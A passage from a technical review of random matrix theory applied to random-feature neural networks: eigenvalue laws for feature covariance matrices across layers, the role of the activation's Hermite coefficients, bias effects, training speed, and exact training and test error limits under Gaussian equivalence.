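Piccolo and Schröder see no significant advantage in their method for this model, except that it needs less combinatorics. Its main benefit is that it extends with little extra effort to layers with a bias. The moment method is better suited to studying large eigenvalues, because a high moment depends mostly on the top of the spectrum. Benigni and Péché remark in the preprint that for odd f, moments of order above log n₁ would also control the largest eigenvalue. They also extended the moment count to several layers.

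Neither theorem covers weights with infinite variance, and both assume independent entries. Speicher's *Non-linear random matrices* drops the independence assumption and studies functions of the entries of symmetric matrices whose distribution does not change under rotations. It starts with polynomials.

### Functions with corners and jumps

Neither theorem covers the ReLU, the absolute value or the sign function. For Gaussian weights, the result of Louart and colleagues already covers the first two, since they are Lipschitz. Simulations also suggest that the predicted law holds for functions with corners. Piccolo and Schröder measured the distance between the eigenvalue histogram and the predicted law for a centred and scaled absolute value. Without bias, this distance fell in inverse proportion to the width of the layer.

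For other weights, a cruder comparison than the Taylor argument is enough. Let P be a polynomial of fixed degree, and sort the singular values of f(WX/√n₀)/√m and P(WX/√n₀)/√m by size. By the Hoffman-Wielandt inequality, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding singular values, divided by n₁, is at most the average squared difference between the entries of f(WX/√n₀) and P(WX/√n₀). By the central limit theorem, this average tends to the mean of (f(ξ) − P(ξ))² if f grows no faster than a power of x and has only a few jumps.

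The Hermite expansion of f supplies polynomials that make this mean as small as desired. For the ReLU, whose total variance is 0.341, the terms above degree four contribute only 0.0046, or 1.4 per cent. As the degree increases, θ₁ and θ₂ of the polynomial approach those of f. The theorem for polynomials of fixed degree therefore extends, with convergence in probability, to the ReLU, the absolute value and the sign function, including the case of weights of ±1. The inequality bounds only an average over all singular values, so it gives no information about outliers.

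## 2017 to 2021: does the spectrum survive many layers?

All of these theorems stop after one hidden layer. A deep network repeats the step. Starting from Y₀ = X, layer l computes

Yₗ = f(WₗYₗ₋₁/√nₗ₋₁),

where nₗ is the number of neurons in layer l and every layer has its own independent weight matrix Wₗ. In what follows f is centred and scaled to θ₁ = 1 unless the text says otherwise, so the entries of every layer have variance close to one. The feature covariance matrix of layer l is Mₗ = YₗYₗᵀ/m.

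The one-layer theorems describe M₁. They do not apply to M₂ because they assume an input matrix with independent entries, and the entries of Y₁, the second layer's input, depend on each other.

Pennington and Worah nevertheless conjectured that for θ₂ = 0 the eigenvalue distribution stays the same through any number of layers. They were motivated by a limitation of batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales each feature to unit variance over a batch of data. This fixes the trace of the covariance matrix and hence the average eigenvalue, but a few eigenvalues can still be far larger than the rest. Methods that equalise all the eigenvalues exist, but they can be very slow. An activation function with θ₂ = 0 would control the whole distribution without extra computation.

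### The ten-layer experiment

Pennington and Worah tested the same five piecewise linear functions as in the one-layer check. They passed Gaussian data through ten random layers and compared the eigenvalue histogram at layer 10 with the predicted density for layer 1. As the width grew to 5,000, the area between the histogram and the density shrank towards zero for the absolute value, which has θ₂ = 0, but levelled off at a positive value for the other four functions.

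The caption gives ψ = 3/2 but the text gives ψ = 1, and this discrepancy matters more with ten layers than with one. If each layer had two thirds as many neurons as the one before, n₁₀/m would be about 0.017 for φ = 1. The eigenvalues at layer 10 would then lie between about 0.75 and 1.28, whereas the prediction for layer 1 runs from 0.03 to 3.30. The two spectra could not have agreed, so the hidden layers must all have had the same width, whatever the ratio between the input and the first layer.

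### A proof for bounded analytic functions

Benigni and Péché proved a version of the conjecture in 2019. The number of layers L is fixed, and the entries of X and of all the weight matrices are independent with the tails of the one-layer theorem. The function f has θ₂ = 0, satisfies the same derivative bound as before and is also bounded. A rescaling at each layer keeps the variance of the entries at one. The eigenvalue histogram of M_L then converges almost surely to the Marchenko-Pastur law with shape parameter

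φ/(ψ₀ψ₁ ⋯ ψ_{L−1}), where ψₚ is the limit of nₚ/nₚ₊₁.

Most of the factors cancel, leaving n_L/m, so the input dimension and the widths of the earlier layers do not affect the limit.

The function cos x − e^(−1/2) meets all the conditions. It is bounded and even, its derivatives never exceed 1 in absolute value, and e^(−1/2) is the mean of cos ξ. Its θ₁ is about 0.200, so multiplying the function by 2.24 gives θ₁ = 1. The absolute value, used in the ten-layer experiment, is neither bounded nor analytic. None of the four functions with θ₂ = 0 that Pennington and Worah plotted meets the conditions. The wave-like one satisfies the derivative bound but is unbounded because it contains a linear term. A separate theorem in the same paper covers polynomials with θ₂ = 0, such as x² − 1 and x³ − 3x.

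The proof needs a bounded f because it replaces f by a polynomial that is accurate only on a limited interval. The inputs of the second layer are weighted sums of the features, which rarely leave this interval if the features are bounded.

### Counting graphs one layer at a time

The graph argument works backwards from the last layer. For f(x) = xᵏ, an entry of Y₂ expands into a sum over k inner indices as in the one-layer proof, with W₂ in place of W and Y₁ in place of X. Each entry of W₂ must still occur at least twice, but the entries of Y₁ need not, because they are dependent.

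Pairing the weights leaves a product of entries of Y₁, which defines a new graph between the inner indices l and the columns μ. Benigni and Péché show that a term survives in the limit only if this new graph is again a tree of cycles. One can then expand the entries of Y₁ in the same way until only entries of W₁ and X remain.

When θ₂ = 0, cycles longer than 2 again vanish at the last layer because each niche on such a cycle contributes the mean of f′, which is zero. Only the trees of double edges remain. A double edge between i and μ represents Y₂(i,μ)², which has 2k inner indices. Pairing them produces k factors of the form Y₁(l,μ)², or k double edges that meet at column μ. A tree with q double edges therefore becomes kq double edges one layer down and k²q two layers down. After the rescaling, each generation contributes a total factor of one, so the result depends only on the choice of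 rows and columns in the last layer, which gives the Narayana numbers with c = n_L/m.

The growing number of edges also explains why L must stay fixed. The degree of the polynomial that approximates f increases with the matrix size, and the error terms stay small only if this degree is below log n₁/((L − 1) log log n₁). The theorem therefore does not cover networks whose depth grows with their width.

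If θ₂ is positive, longer cycles survive, and they contribute in more ways than in a single layer. For a rectangle in Y₂, the weights in each of the two rows share an inner index. These two indices can be equal or different, since the entries of Y₁ are correlated. The mean of the product is therefore

θ₂²(1/n₁ + θ₂²/n₀),

where the first term comes from equal indices and the second from different ones. Benigni and Péché did not work out the sum of all such contributions.

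### Does the spectrum narrow with depth?

After stating their theorem, Benigni and Péché remark that the spectrum becomes less spread out as L grows. Since the shape parameter is n_L/m, this happens only if the layers get narrower. With 4,000 data points and layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 neurons, the eigenvalues of M₁ range from 0.25 to 2.25, those of M₂ from 0.42 to 1.83, and those of M₃ from 0.56 to 1.56. If every layer has 1,000 neurons, the range stays at 0.25 to 2.25, as conjectured. The spectrum becomes more spread out if the layers get wider.

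The remark also refers to a different matrix, Y_LᵀY_L/n_L, which is divided by n_L instead of m and has shape parameter m/n_L. Its eigenvalues spread out as the layers get narrower. In the same example, the nonzero eigenvalues range from 1 to 9 at the first layer and from 9 to 25 at the third.

### Nearly orthogonal data

In 2020 Fan and Wang took another route in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, which also gives the limit for positive θ₂. They hold the data fixed, assume Gaussian weights, and study the Gram matrix Gₗ = YₗᵀYₗ/nₗ. Given the features of layer l − 1, Gₗ behaves like a sample covariance matrix, as in the one-layer argument with fixed data. The expansion of its population covariance K applies again, with Gₗ₋₁ in place of XᵀX/n₀:

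K ≈ (1 − θ₂)I + θ₂Gₗ₋₁.

Let μₗ be the limiting spectral distribution of Gₗ and γ the limit of m/nₗ. The eigenvalues of K are 1 − θ₂ + θ₂λ, with λ distributed according to μₗ₋₁, and the transform g of μₗ solves the general Marchenko-Pastur equation

g(z) = ∫ μₗ₋₁(dλ) / ((1 − θ₂ + θ₂λ)(1 − γ − γzg(z)) − z).

Fan and Wang use the name Marchenko-Pastur map for the step from the eigenvalue distribution of K to that of Gₗ. Starting with the spectrum of the data and applying the map once per layer gives the spectrum of the last layer.

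The approximation for K requires nearly orthogonal data points. Every x·x/n₀ must be close to 1, and x·x′/n₀ must be much smaller than m^(−1/4) for every pair of different points. The largest singular value of X/√n₀ and the sum of the squared deviations of x·x/n₀ from 1 must also stay bounded. Independent data points with suitable concentration meet these conditions, even if their coordinates are correlated, because their normalized inner products are only of order √(log n₀/n₀). The features of each layer must then be nearly orthogonal too. This is plausible because a pair of points with correlation ρ has a correlation of about θ₂ρ after the next layer, plus a random error of order 1/√nₗ.

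The function f must be twice differentiable with bounded first and second derivatives. This allows tanh, the sigmoid, the cosine and three of the four functions that Pennington and Worah plotted, but not polynomials of degree two or more, the ReLU or the absolute value. *Deterministic equivalent of the Conjugate Kernel matrix associated to Artificial Neural Networks* (Chouard, 2023) extends the multi-layer result to activation functions that are not differentiable everywhere. Its covariance estimates require only a Lipschitz function, such as the ReLU or the absolute value. The paper also bounds the speed of convergence and approximates the resolvent itself, which gives information about eigenvectors.

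### From the recursion to the conjecture

For θ₂ = 0 the population covariance K is approximately the identity, and μₗ is the Marchenko-Pastur law with shape parameter m/nₗ, which proves the conjecture again. It also follows that μₗ does not depend on the spectrum of the data, because μₗ₋₁ has dropped out of the equation. A single layer with θ₂ = 0 therefore replaces the data's spectrum with a Marchenko-Pastur law rather than preserving it. The two spectra coincide when the data have independent entries and n₁ = n₀, but they can be very different when the data's coordinates are correlated.

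For positive θ₂, the variance of the eigenvalues shows what happens. The average eigenvalue of Gₗ is 1, and sampling noise adds m/nₗ to the variance of the eigenvalues of K. The variance sₗ for layer l therefore follows the rule

sₗ = θ₂²sₗ₋₁ + m/nₗ.

If all layers have n neurons and θ₂ is below 1, sₗ approaches (m/n)/(1 − θ₂²). The contribution of the original data is multiplied by θ₂² at each layer. If f is linear, this contribution doesn't shrink, and the variance grows by m/n with every layer.

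The next table lists the second moment of the eigenvalues, computed with this rule, for the five functions from the ten-layer experiment. The data are Gaussian and n₀ = n₁ = … = m.

| θ₂ | Layer 1 | Layer 10 | Limit for many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.498 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.733 (ReLU) | 2.54 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 0.884 | 2.78 | 5.28 | 5.59 |
| 1 (linear) | 3 | 12 | none |

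Only the first row stays constant, so only one of the five curves in the experiment fell to zero. The change from layer 1 to layer 10 is of order θ₂⁴, so it is small even for θ₂ = 0.498. Pennington and Worah had noticed in their plots that a small positive θ₂ may not distort the eigenvalues much.

Fan and Wang tested the full distribution in two simulations with five hidden layers and a rescaled arctangent as f. One used 3,000 Gaussian data points of dimension 1,000 and layers of 6,000 neurons. The other used 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and layers of 10,000 neurons. The histograms closely matched the computed densities in both. Because the images have large inner products with each other, Fan and Wang first removed the ten leading principal components from the image data. For the Gram matrix of the features, the match was close even without this step.

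In the Gaussian simulation, the range of the eigenvalues grew from layer to layer. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) describes the same effect, along with a growing share of small eigenvalues, for the population covariance matrix of three-layer networks with sigmoid and sign functions. So with ordinary activation functions, the conditioning of the features gets worse with depth, as Pennington and Worah feared.

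### Adding a random bias

Practical networks usually add a constant, the bias, to the input of each neuron. Piccolo and Schröder studied one layer of this kind,

Y = f(WX/√n₀ + B),

where all entries in row i of B equal the same Gaussian number bᵢ, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_b. The inputs of f then have variance 1 + σ_b², and f must be centred for this variance.

The bias rules out θ₂ = 0. Neuron i applies the shifted function f(x + bᵢ), so θ₂ becomes the average over b of the squared mean slope of f(ξ + b). This average is zero only if the mean slope is zero for every b. The mean of f(ξ + b) would then not depend on b, which is possible only if f is constant. For the absolute value, the mean slope is positive when the bias is positive and negative when it is negative, and squaring prevents the two from cancelling. In this example, θ₂ ≈ 0.28 when σ_b = 0.5 and θ₁ = 1.

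The mean output of a neuron also depends on its bias, so the rows of Y have different means even if f is centred overall. These means form a rank-one matrix. Piccolo and Schröder prove that M has a single outlier near n₁θ₁,b, where θ₁,b is the variance of the mean outputs. In the same example θ₁,b is about 0.035, so a layer of 3,000 neurons has one eigenvalue near 105.

For the bulk, their theorem gives the Pennington-Worah law with θ₁ − θ₁,b in place of θ₁. This seems to be only an approximation, because once the row means are removed, the i-th diagonal entry of M tends to the variance of f(ξ + bᵢ), which differs between neurons, while the quartic uses one variance for all of them. The spread of these variances increases the second moment of the bulk. In the example with φ = 1 and ψ = 2, the second moment rises from about 1.44 to 1.47, which would be hard to see in a histogram. This does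 not affect the positive θ₂ or the outlier.

Piccolo and Schröder prove results only for the first layer. They state in the abstract that with a bias no activation function can preserve the distribution from layer to layer, but in the text they say only that they do not expect the one-layer law to hold in deeper layers, because the entries of Y₁ are correlated for every f.

They supported this with simulations of the centred and scaled absolute value for φ = 1 and ψ = 2. The histogram converged to the one-layer law at every depth they tried without bias, but not with σ_b = 0.5. Rescaling each layer's features to unit variance kept the histograms from drifting far, but they still differed from the prediction. These simulations cover only one function and one size of bias. The recursion for nearly orthogonal data supports the same conclusion, since any positive θ₂ changes the law from layer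 to layer. Chouard's theorem also gives a limit for deep networks with biases.

### Would such functions speed up training?

Pennington and Worah suggested that activation functions with θ₂ near zero might speed up training, at least in its early phase, and left the question to future work. A 2021 survey, *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications in Deep Learning*, repeated the suggestion and called for further investigation.

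The Hermite expansion reveals a cost. Training computes gradients by backpropagation, which works from the output layer back to the input. In a wide random network with layers of equal width, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by about

E f′(ξ)² = a₁² + 2a₂² + 3a₃² + …

Since θ₁ = 1, the squared coefficients sum to 1, and this factor is at least θ₂ + 2(1 − θ₂) = 2 − θ₂. It equals 1 only when f is linear. When θ₂ = 0, the squared gradient at least doubles at every layer and grows by a factor of more than a billion over 30 layers.

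Pennington and Worah also hoped in 2017 to combine a well-conditioned feature covariance matrix with an input-output Jacobian whose singular values are all close to one. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and earlier work by Pennington and others had found that networks train much faster when its singular values have this property. But with a centred f, θ₂ = 0 and a constant feature variance, the singular values cannot all stay near one.

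Fan and Wang also derived the spectrum of the neural tangent kernel, which describes training when all layers learn. It is the Gram matrix of the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to all weights, and its eigenvalues are the rates at which the errors on the training data initially shrink. For θ₂ = 0, its limiting law is the Marchenko-Pastur law of the last layer, shifted to the right by

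a + a² + … + aᴸ, where a = E f′(ξ)².

For the scaled cosine, a is about 2.16. With five layers and n₅ = m, the shift is about 86, and nearly all eigenvalues lie between 86 and 90. All errors then shrink at almost the same rate, so the suggestion is right in this narrow sense. But with a kernel this close to a multiple of the identity, fitting one data point hardly changes the predictions for the others.

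Training may also need unequal eigenvalues. Fan and Wang trained a network with three hidden layers of 800 neurons on 1,000 data points whose targets came from a single neuron. During training, the bulk of the spectrum stretched and a few large outliers appeared. The first two eigenvectors of the trained Gram matrix accounted for 96 per cent of the variance of the targets.

The most direct experiment is by Richemond and Guo (2019), in *Static Activation Function Normalization*. They removed the mean and the linear part from common activation functions, which turns the ReLU into |x| − √(2/π) up to a constant factor. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, starting from orthogonal weight matrices. Networks with the new function could be trained with up to 60 layers, whereas ReLU networks failed beyond about 30. With 30 layers of 1,024 neurons, the new function matched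 the final accuracy of tanh after about 25 passes through the data, while the ReLU barely converged.

Other results weaken this apparent support for the suggestion. Tanh did equally well with θ₂/θ₁ = 0.93, removing the linear part from other functions brought no comparable gain, and the modified ReLU helped much less with 128 neurons per layer. A simpler explanation is that the absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere, so a square layer with orthogonal weights has an orthogonal Jacobian, and gradients keep their length at any depth. The ReLU, by contrast, has slope zero for half of its inputs.

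The experiment also did not keep θ₁ at 1. For standard Gaussian inputs, |x| − √(2/π) has variance 0.363, so the second layer receives smaller inputs, and subtracting √(2/π) no longer centres the function there. The deeper layers therefore did not satisfy the conditions of the conjecture. Richemond and Guo found that |x| without the constant trained at least as well in the narrower network. Removing the constant gives the features a large mean but leaves the slopes unchanged, which again suggests that the gradients are the cause.

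Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023), in *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings*, compared many activation functions in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each data point to mean zero and variance one. They rank functions by their isometry strength,

2 − θ₂/θ₁,

which is 1 for a linear function, about 1.27 for the ReLU and 2 for any function with θ₂ = 0. In the limit of infinite width with a fixed batch of data, they prove that the Gram matrix of the batch approaches the identity, and that a measure of its distance from the identity eventually falls by at least this factor per layer.

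Joudaki and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, networks with ten layers of 1,000 neurons trained faster when the isometry strength was clearly larger. The correlation disappeared in deeper networks, and they suspect that exploding gradients are the reason. The calculation above supports this explanation, because the isometry strength is also the lower bound on the growth of the squared gradient per layer. A function that makes the features more nearly orthogonal also makes the gradients grow faster, and with enough layers the gradient growth can outweigh the benefit of orthogonality.

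The functions in this comparison differ in much more than θ₂, so even the ten-layer result does not isolate the effect of θ₂. A cleaner experiment would hold θ₁ at 1, vary θ₂ with independent Gaussian weights, as in the 2017 simulations, and measure the training time. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

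## 2017 to 2026: from the spectrum to training and test error

The training experiments above update every layer. If only the output weights are trained, the problem is ridge regression, and its training and test errors have exact limits. Pennington and Worah computed the first of these limits in 2017, for a task with random labels that are independent of the inputs.

### Memorising random targets

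Pennington and Worah gave each data point a target drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The inputs cannot predict such targets, so the training error measures only how much the model can memorise.

Let Q = (YᵀY/m + γI)⁻¹. The training error of ridge regression is (γ²/m)yᵀQ²y, and averaging over the random targets y turns it into (γ²/m) tr Q². This is −γ² times the derivative of (1/m) tr Q with respect to γ. The Gram matrix and M have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so with c = n₁/m

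(1/m) tr Q = (1 − c)/γ + c g(−γ),

and differentiating gives

E_train = 1 − c + cγ² g′(−γ).

Here γ²g′(−γ) is the average of (γ/(λ + γ))² over the eigenvalues λ of M. Zero eigenvalues contribute the most to this average, and eigenvalues far above γ contribute almost nothing.

As γ falls to zero, only the zero eigenvalues still count, and the error tends to 1 − rank(Y)/m. For a nonlinear f the rank is the smaller of n₁ and m, while for a linear f it cannot exceed n₀ either. Pennington and Worah plotted two cases, both with half as many inputs as data points (φ = 1/2). With ψ = 1/2 there are as many features as data points, and the error is 0 for nonlinear functions and 1/2 for linear ones. With ψ = 3/4 there are two thirds as many features as data points, and the errors are 1/3 and 1/2. (The caption describes the first case as having more features than data points, but these ratios make the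 two numbers equal.)

With a positive penalty, the error also depends on θ₂. The next table lists the error for φ = ψ = 1/2, with each function scaled so that θ₁ = 1.

| Function | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.500 | 0.519 | 0.646 |
| ReLU | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.536 |
| Absolute value | 0.050 | 0.156 | 0.447 |

For the absolute value, the formula reduces to √(γ/(γ + 4)). The order of the rows reflects the widths of the three spectra. All three spectra have mean 1, and (γ/(λ + γ))² is convex in λ, so a wider spread of eigenvalues tends to raise its average.

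In the simulations with random quintic polynomials, Pennington and Worah varied θ₁/θ₂ − 1 from 10⁻⁸ to 100. Functions at the lower end behaved like linear ones unless the penalty was very small. This is because the noise part of the Gaussian equivalent raises the linear model's zero eigenvalues only to about θ₁ − θ₂, and a penalty well above that level suppresses their effect. At the upper end, even a large penalty reduced accuracy on the training data only slightly. They concluded that functions with small θ₂ might have "enhanced expressive power".

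### Why test error needs more than the spectrum

A test error is only interesting if the target depends on the input. Let the target be h(x) plus noise of variance τ², and let β be the fitted output weights. For a new input, the mean squared distance between the prediction and h(x) is

E h(x)² − 2βᵀk + βᵀΣβ,

where k lists the covariances between h(x) and each feature, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features for the given weights W. By the same expansion as for the data kernel K, Σ is close to θ₂WWᵀ/n₀ + (θ₁ − θ₂)I. For a linear target h(x) = b·x, the i-th entry of k is close to a₁ b·wᵢ/√n₀, where wᵢ is the weight vector of neuron i.

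Like the training error, these terms depend on how the targets line up with the eigenvectors of YᵀY, and they also depend on how β lines up with k and Σ. The eigenvalues of M therefore do not determine them. This alignment does not matter for random targets, because on average they have no preferred direction. According to Mei and Montanari, the Pennington-Worah law alone does not give the test error because the error also depends on singular vectors.

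### Regression without a penalty

For features with a simple covariance the eigenvalues are still enough. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, studied regression with γ → 0, which selects the shortest weight vector among those that fit the training data best. Suppose that the features are independent with variance one and that the target is a linear combination of them, with a coefficient vector of length r. The test error then tends to

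τ²c/(1 − c) for c < 1,

r²(1 − 1/c) + τ²/(c − 1) for c > 1.

The terms with τ² come from the noise in the training targets, which the regression divides by the eigenvalues of M. As c approaches 1, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, about (1 − √c)², approaches zero and the error diverges. As the number of features grows past the number of data points, this eigenvalue rises again and this part of the error falls. The term with r² appears because m data points can determine only m of the n₁ coefficients.

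In double descent, test error falls, peaks where the model can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. In this simple model, the lowest error always occurs before the peak, with fewer features than data points.

Hastie and colleagues also treated random features with θ₂ = 0, which they call purely nonlinear, and found the same limits as for independent Gaussian features, whatever the input dimension. Their simulations with the centred and scaled absolute value, 100 inputs and 200 data points agree with the formula. These results assume that the target is linear in the features. For the absolute value, this makes the target a sum of terms |wᵢ·x| that use the network's own weights, so the results are weak evidence that such functions perform well on other targets.

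### A target that depends on the input

Mei and Montanari replaced this target by a function of the input itself. They draw data points and weight vectors uniformly from a sphere of radius √n₀, which makes little difference to the limit. The function f needs a derivative almost everywhere, and neither may grow faster than an exponential; a₀, a₁ and θ₁ − θ₂ must all be nonzero. The target has a linear part b·x of variance S = |b|² and a random nonlinear part of variance N. For every fixed γ > 0 the test error tends to

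S·B + (N + τ²)·V + N.

B and V are the limits of the bias and the variance for a linear target. The nonlinear part of the target acts exactly like noise, except that it also adds the term N to the error because the model never learns it. Mei and Montanari tested this with ReLU features on three targets: x₁ with noise of variance 0.5, and x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 without noise. In all three, N + τ² is 0.5, and the simulated error curves nearly coincide.

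To derive B and V, they build a larger matrix with the feature matrix in its off-diagonal blocks and multiples of WWᵀ and XᵀX in its diagonal blocks. Derivatives of its log-determinant give the traces that make up the test error, and removing one row and column at a time gives equations for the larger matrix's Stieltjes transform. The final formulas are long rational functions of the size ratios, θ₂/(θ₁ − θ₂), and the product gv from the quartic at z = −γ. The test error also depends on the eigenvectors, but in this symmetric model the same transform g accounts for their effect.

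(The paper defines its parameter ζ once as the ratio μ₁/μ⋆ and twice as the square of that ratio. The formulas need the first version, so that ζ² = θ₂/(θ₁ − θ₂).)

For n₁ < m and γ → 0, the Gaussian equivalent leads to the result for a linear target without any of this machinery. Each feature is then a noisy linear measurement of x. Even with unlimited training data, the best prediction of b·x from n₁ such measurements misses a fraction

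R = the average of 1/(1 + ζ²ω) over the eigenvalues ω of WᵀW/n₀

of its variance. Because everything is Gaussian, the missing part is independent of the features and acts as additional noise in the training targets. The test error is therefore

RS + (RS + τ²)c/(1 − c).

For the ReLU with m = 3n₀, S = 1 and no noise, this is about 0.62 at n₁ = m/2, close to the lowest value before the peak. At n₁ = m the error diverges. Mei and Montanari's formula gives 0.17 at n₁ = 2m and a limit of 0.028 for very wide layers. The second descent goes much lower than the first, unlike in the model with independent features. Bias and variance both diverge at the peak and decrease steadily beyond it. In their plots, the peak disappears when they choose the best γ for each width.

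Very wide layers sometimes need no penalty at all. As n₁ grows, the regression approaches one that uses the kernel K. Since K is close to θ₂XᵀX/n₀ + (θ₁ − θ₂)I, this is ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty already built in, which Mei and Montanari call self-induced regularisation. For a linear target with noise, the ideal kernel is proportional to S·XᵀX/n₀ + τ²I. If S/τ² is larger than θ₂/(θ₁ − θ₂), the built-in penalty is already too strong, and the best γ is zero. Otherwise some additional penalty helps. Their expression for the critical signal-to-noise ratio looks complicated and seems to depend on m/n₀, but it simplifies to exactly θ₂/(θ₁ − θ₂). For the ReLU this is 2.75. (The printed proposition has its two inequalities the wrong way round; the text and the plots, for ratios of 5 and 1/10, have them right.)

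### Structured data

These results also apply to some kinds of structured data if the matrices are reinterpreted. In the hidden manifold model, a few hidden Gaussian variables generate each data point through a fixed matrix and a nonlinear function, and the target depends on the hidden variables. This again gives f(WX/√n₀), but X now holds the hidden variables and the features are the data themselves. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues used this model in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) to compute the errors for general convex losses with a ridge penalty. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Hu and Lu report in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020) that a later paper proved these predictions for the Gaussian equivalent.

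The step from the nonlinear features to their Gaussian equivalent still had to be justified. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues justified part of it in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020). A prediction is a weighted sum of many features. If no single weight dominates and the weights do not depend on the data point, a central limit theorem implies that the prediction and b·x are approximately jointly Gaussian, with the same covariances as in the Gaussian equivalent.

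However, trained weights depend on the data, and training the two models gives different weights. A theorem for one fixed weight vector therefore does not show that the two models' errors match.

### Hu and Lu's theorem

Hu and Lu proved that, under certain conditions, the nonlinear model and its Gaussian equivalent have the same limiting training and test errors. Their theorem assumes that the inputs and first-layer weights are Gaussian and that the target is a function of b·x with |b| = 1. The loss must be convex and sufficiently smooth, such as squared error or the logistic loss for classification. The penalty must be strongly convex, as the ridge penalty is, and f must be odd with three bounded derivatives, which allows tanh but not the ReLU. Under these conditions, the training error of the nonlinear model converges to a constant if and only if that of the Gaussian equivalent converges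 to the same constant. The test errors also agree if the limit for the Gaussian equivalent exists and satisfies a mild smoothness condition.

The proof replaces the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones, one data point at a time, a method that goes back to Lindeberg's proof of the central limit theorem. Since there are m replacements, each must change the training error by much less than 1/m.

For the k-th replacement, Hu and Lu start from the problem without data point k. Its solution β′ is independent of that point. Putting the point back, with either version of its feature vector y, changes the solution only slightly, so a quadratic approximation of the objective around β′ is accurate enough. In this approximation y matters through just two numbers:

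- the prediction β′·y;
- the quadratic form yᵀH⁻¹y, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective at β′.

The quadratic form is close to the same constant for both versions of y. The central limit theorem applies to the prediction because β′ does not depend on the point and, as Hu and Lu show separately, none of its entries is too large. Up to logarithmic factors, one replacement changes the expectation of any smooth function of the training error by at most order n₁^(−3/2), so all m replacements together change it by at most order n₁^(−1/2).

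The test error needs one more idea. It depends on the trained weights only through the variance q of the prediction and its covariance p with b·x. If T is the function that turns b·x into the target, the test error tends to the mean of

(T(ξ₁) − pξ₁ − √(q − p²) ξ₂)²,

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables. To find q and p, Hu and Lu add small multiples of them to the training objective. The derivative of the minimum with respect to such a multiple is the value of q or p at the solution. Since their theorem also covers the modified objective, the derivatives agree in both models.

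They expect the restriction to odd functions to be a limitation of the proof. In simulations with 200 inputs and 600 data points, ridge regression on ReLU features already had nearly the same errors as on the Gaussian equivalent. The same was true for logistic regression on tanh features.

### Several random layers

Kanazawa lists two 2023 extensions, by Schröder and colleagues and by Bosch and colleagues, to networks with several random layers before the trained output weights. They apply the Gaussian equivalent layer by layer. With θ₁ = 1, a share θ₂ of the variance of each layer's output is linear in that layer's input, and the rest is fresh noise. After L layers, the share that is linear in the original input is θ₂ᴸ. For the centred and rescaled ReLU, this is 39 per cent after three layers and less than 5 per cent after ten. More neurons can average out some of the noise, but adding layers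 only makes the regression harder if the hidden layers do not learn.

### Zero mean derivative: good memory, nothing learned

When θ₂ = 0, the first layer removes this signal. The Gaussian equivalent is then √θ₁ Z, a matrix of noise independent of X. Regression on it can fit the training targets, as it could with any random numbers, but the fit does not help predict targets for new inputs.

The test error formula shows the same without the equivalent. For a linear target, the covariances in k are proportional to a₁, so they vanish in the limit, and Σ is close to θ₁I. The test error becomes

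S + θ₁|β|².

Always predicting zero gives S, so every nonzero β makes the predictions worse. To the regression the targets look like noise of variance S + τ². Without a penalty the error is

S + (S + τ²)c/(1 − c) for c < 1 and S + (S + τ²)/(c − 1) for c > 1.

These are the noise terms of Hastie and colleagues, except that the signal now counts as noise. A penalty helps only by shrinking β, and the best penalty is infinite.

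Mei and Montanari's theorem excludes θ₂ = 0, but letting θ₂ tend to zero in their formula gives the same result, B = 1 + V. Hu and Lu's theorem allows this case. The covariance p contains the factor a₁, so p is zero and the prediction is independent of b·x. One of the four functions that Pennington and Worah recommended, the odd and bounded one built from the error function, satisfies Hu and Lu's conditions on f. If the task is to predict the sign of b·x, a network with this function is right half the time in the limit.

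The next table uses the earlier example with 500 inputs, 1,000 features and 4,000 data points. The target is linear with variance 1 and no noise, and there is no penalty.

| Function | θ₂/θ₁ | Test error with unlimited data | Test error with 4,000 data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 1/4 for negative x | 0.884 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ReLU | 0.733 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Slope −1/4 for negative x | 0.498 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
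| Absolute value | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |

On random targets, the four nonlinear functions all have a training error of 0.75 here, and the linear function has 0.875. With a penalty, the functions rank in opposite orders on the two tasks. In the earlier setting with φ = ψ = 1/2 and γ = 0.1, the absolute value memorises random targets better than the ReLU, with a training error of 0.16 against 0.23. On the noiseless linear target, the absolute value has a test error of 2.14, against 0.47 for the ReLU and 0.05 for the linear function.

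Pennington and Worah's observation was therefore correct, but it is a poor reason to use such functions. In this model, a small θ₂ increases the capacity to store arbitrary targets but reduces the ability to learn the only kind of target that random features can learn. These functions have no advantage on nonlinear targets either, since the term N remains for every f. An even function such as the absolute value could in principle learn a quadratic target, but only if the numbers of features and data points grow much faster than n₀. At quadratic scaling the simple Gaussian equivalence can fail, which is the subject of *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025).

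The argument also assumes that the inputs have no structure. In an example from Louart and colleagues, two classes differed only in the variances of their coordinates, and an even function with θ₂ = 0 separated them. The argument does not apply to networks that train their first layer either, because training can move the weights towards useful directions.

### Diffusion models: first learn, then memorise

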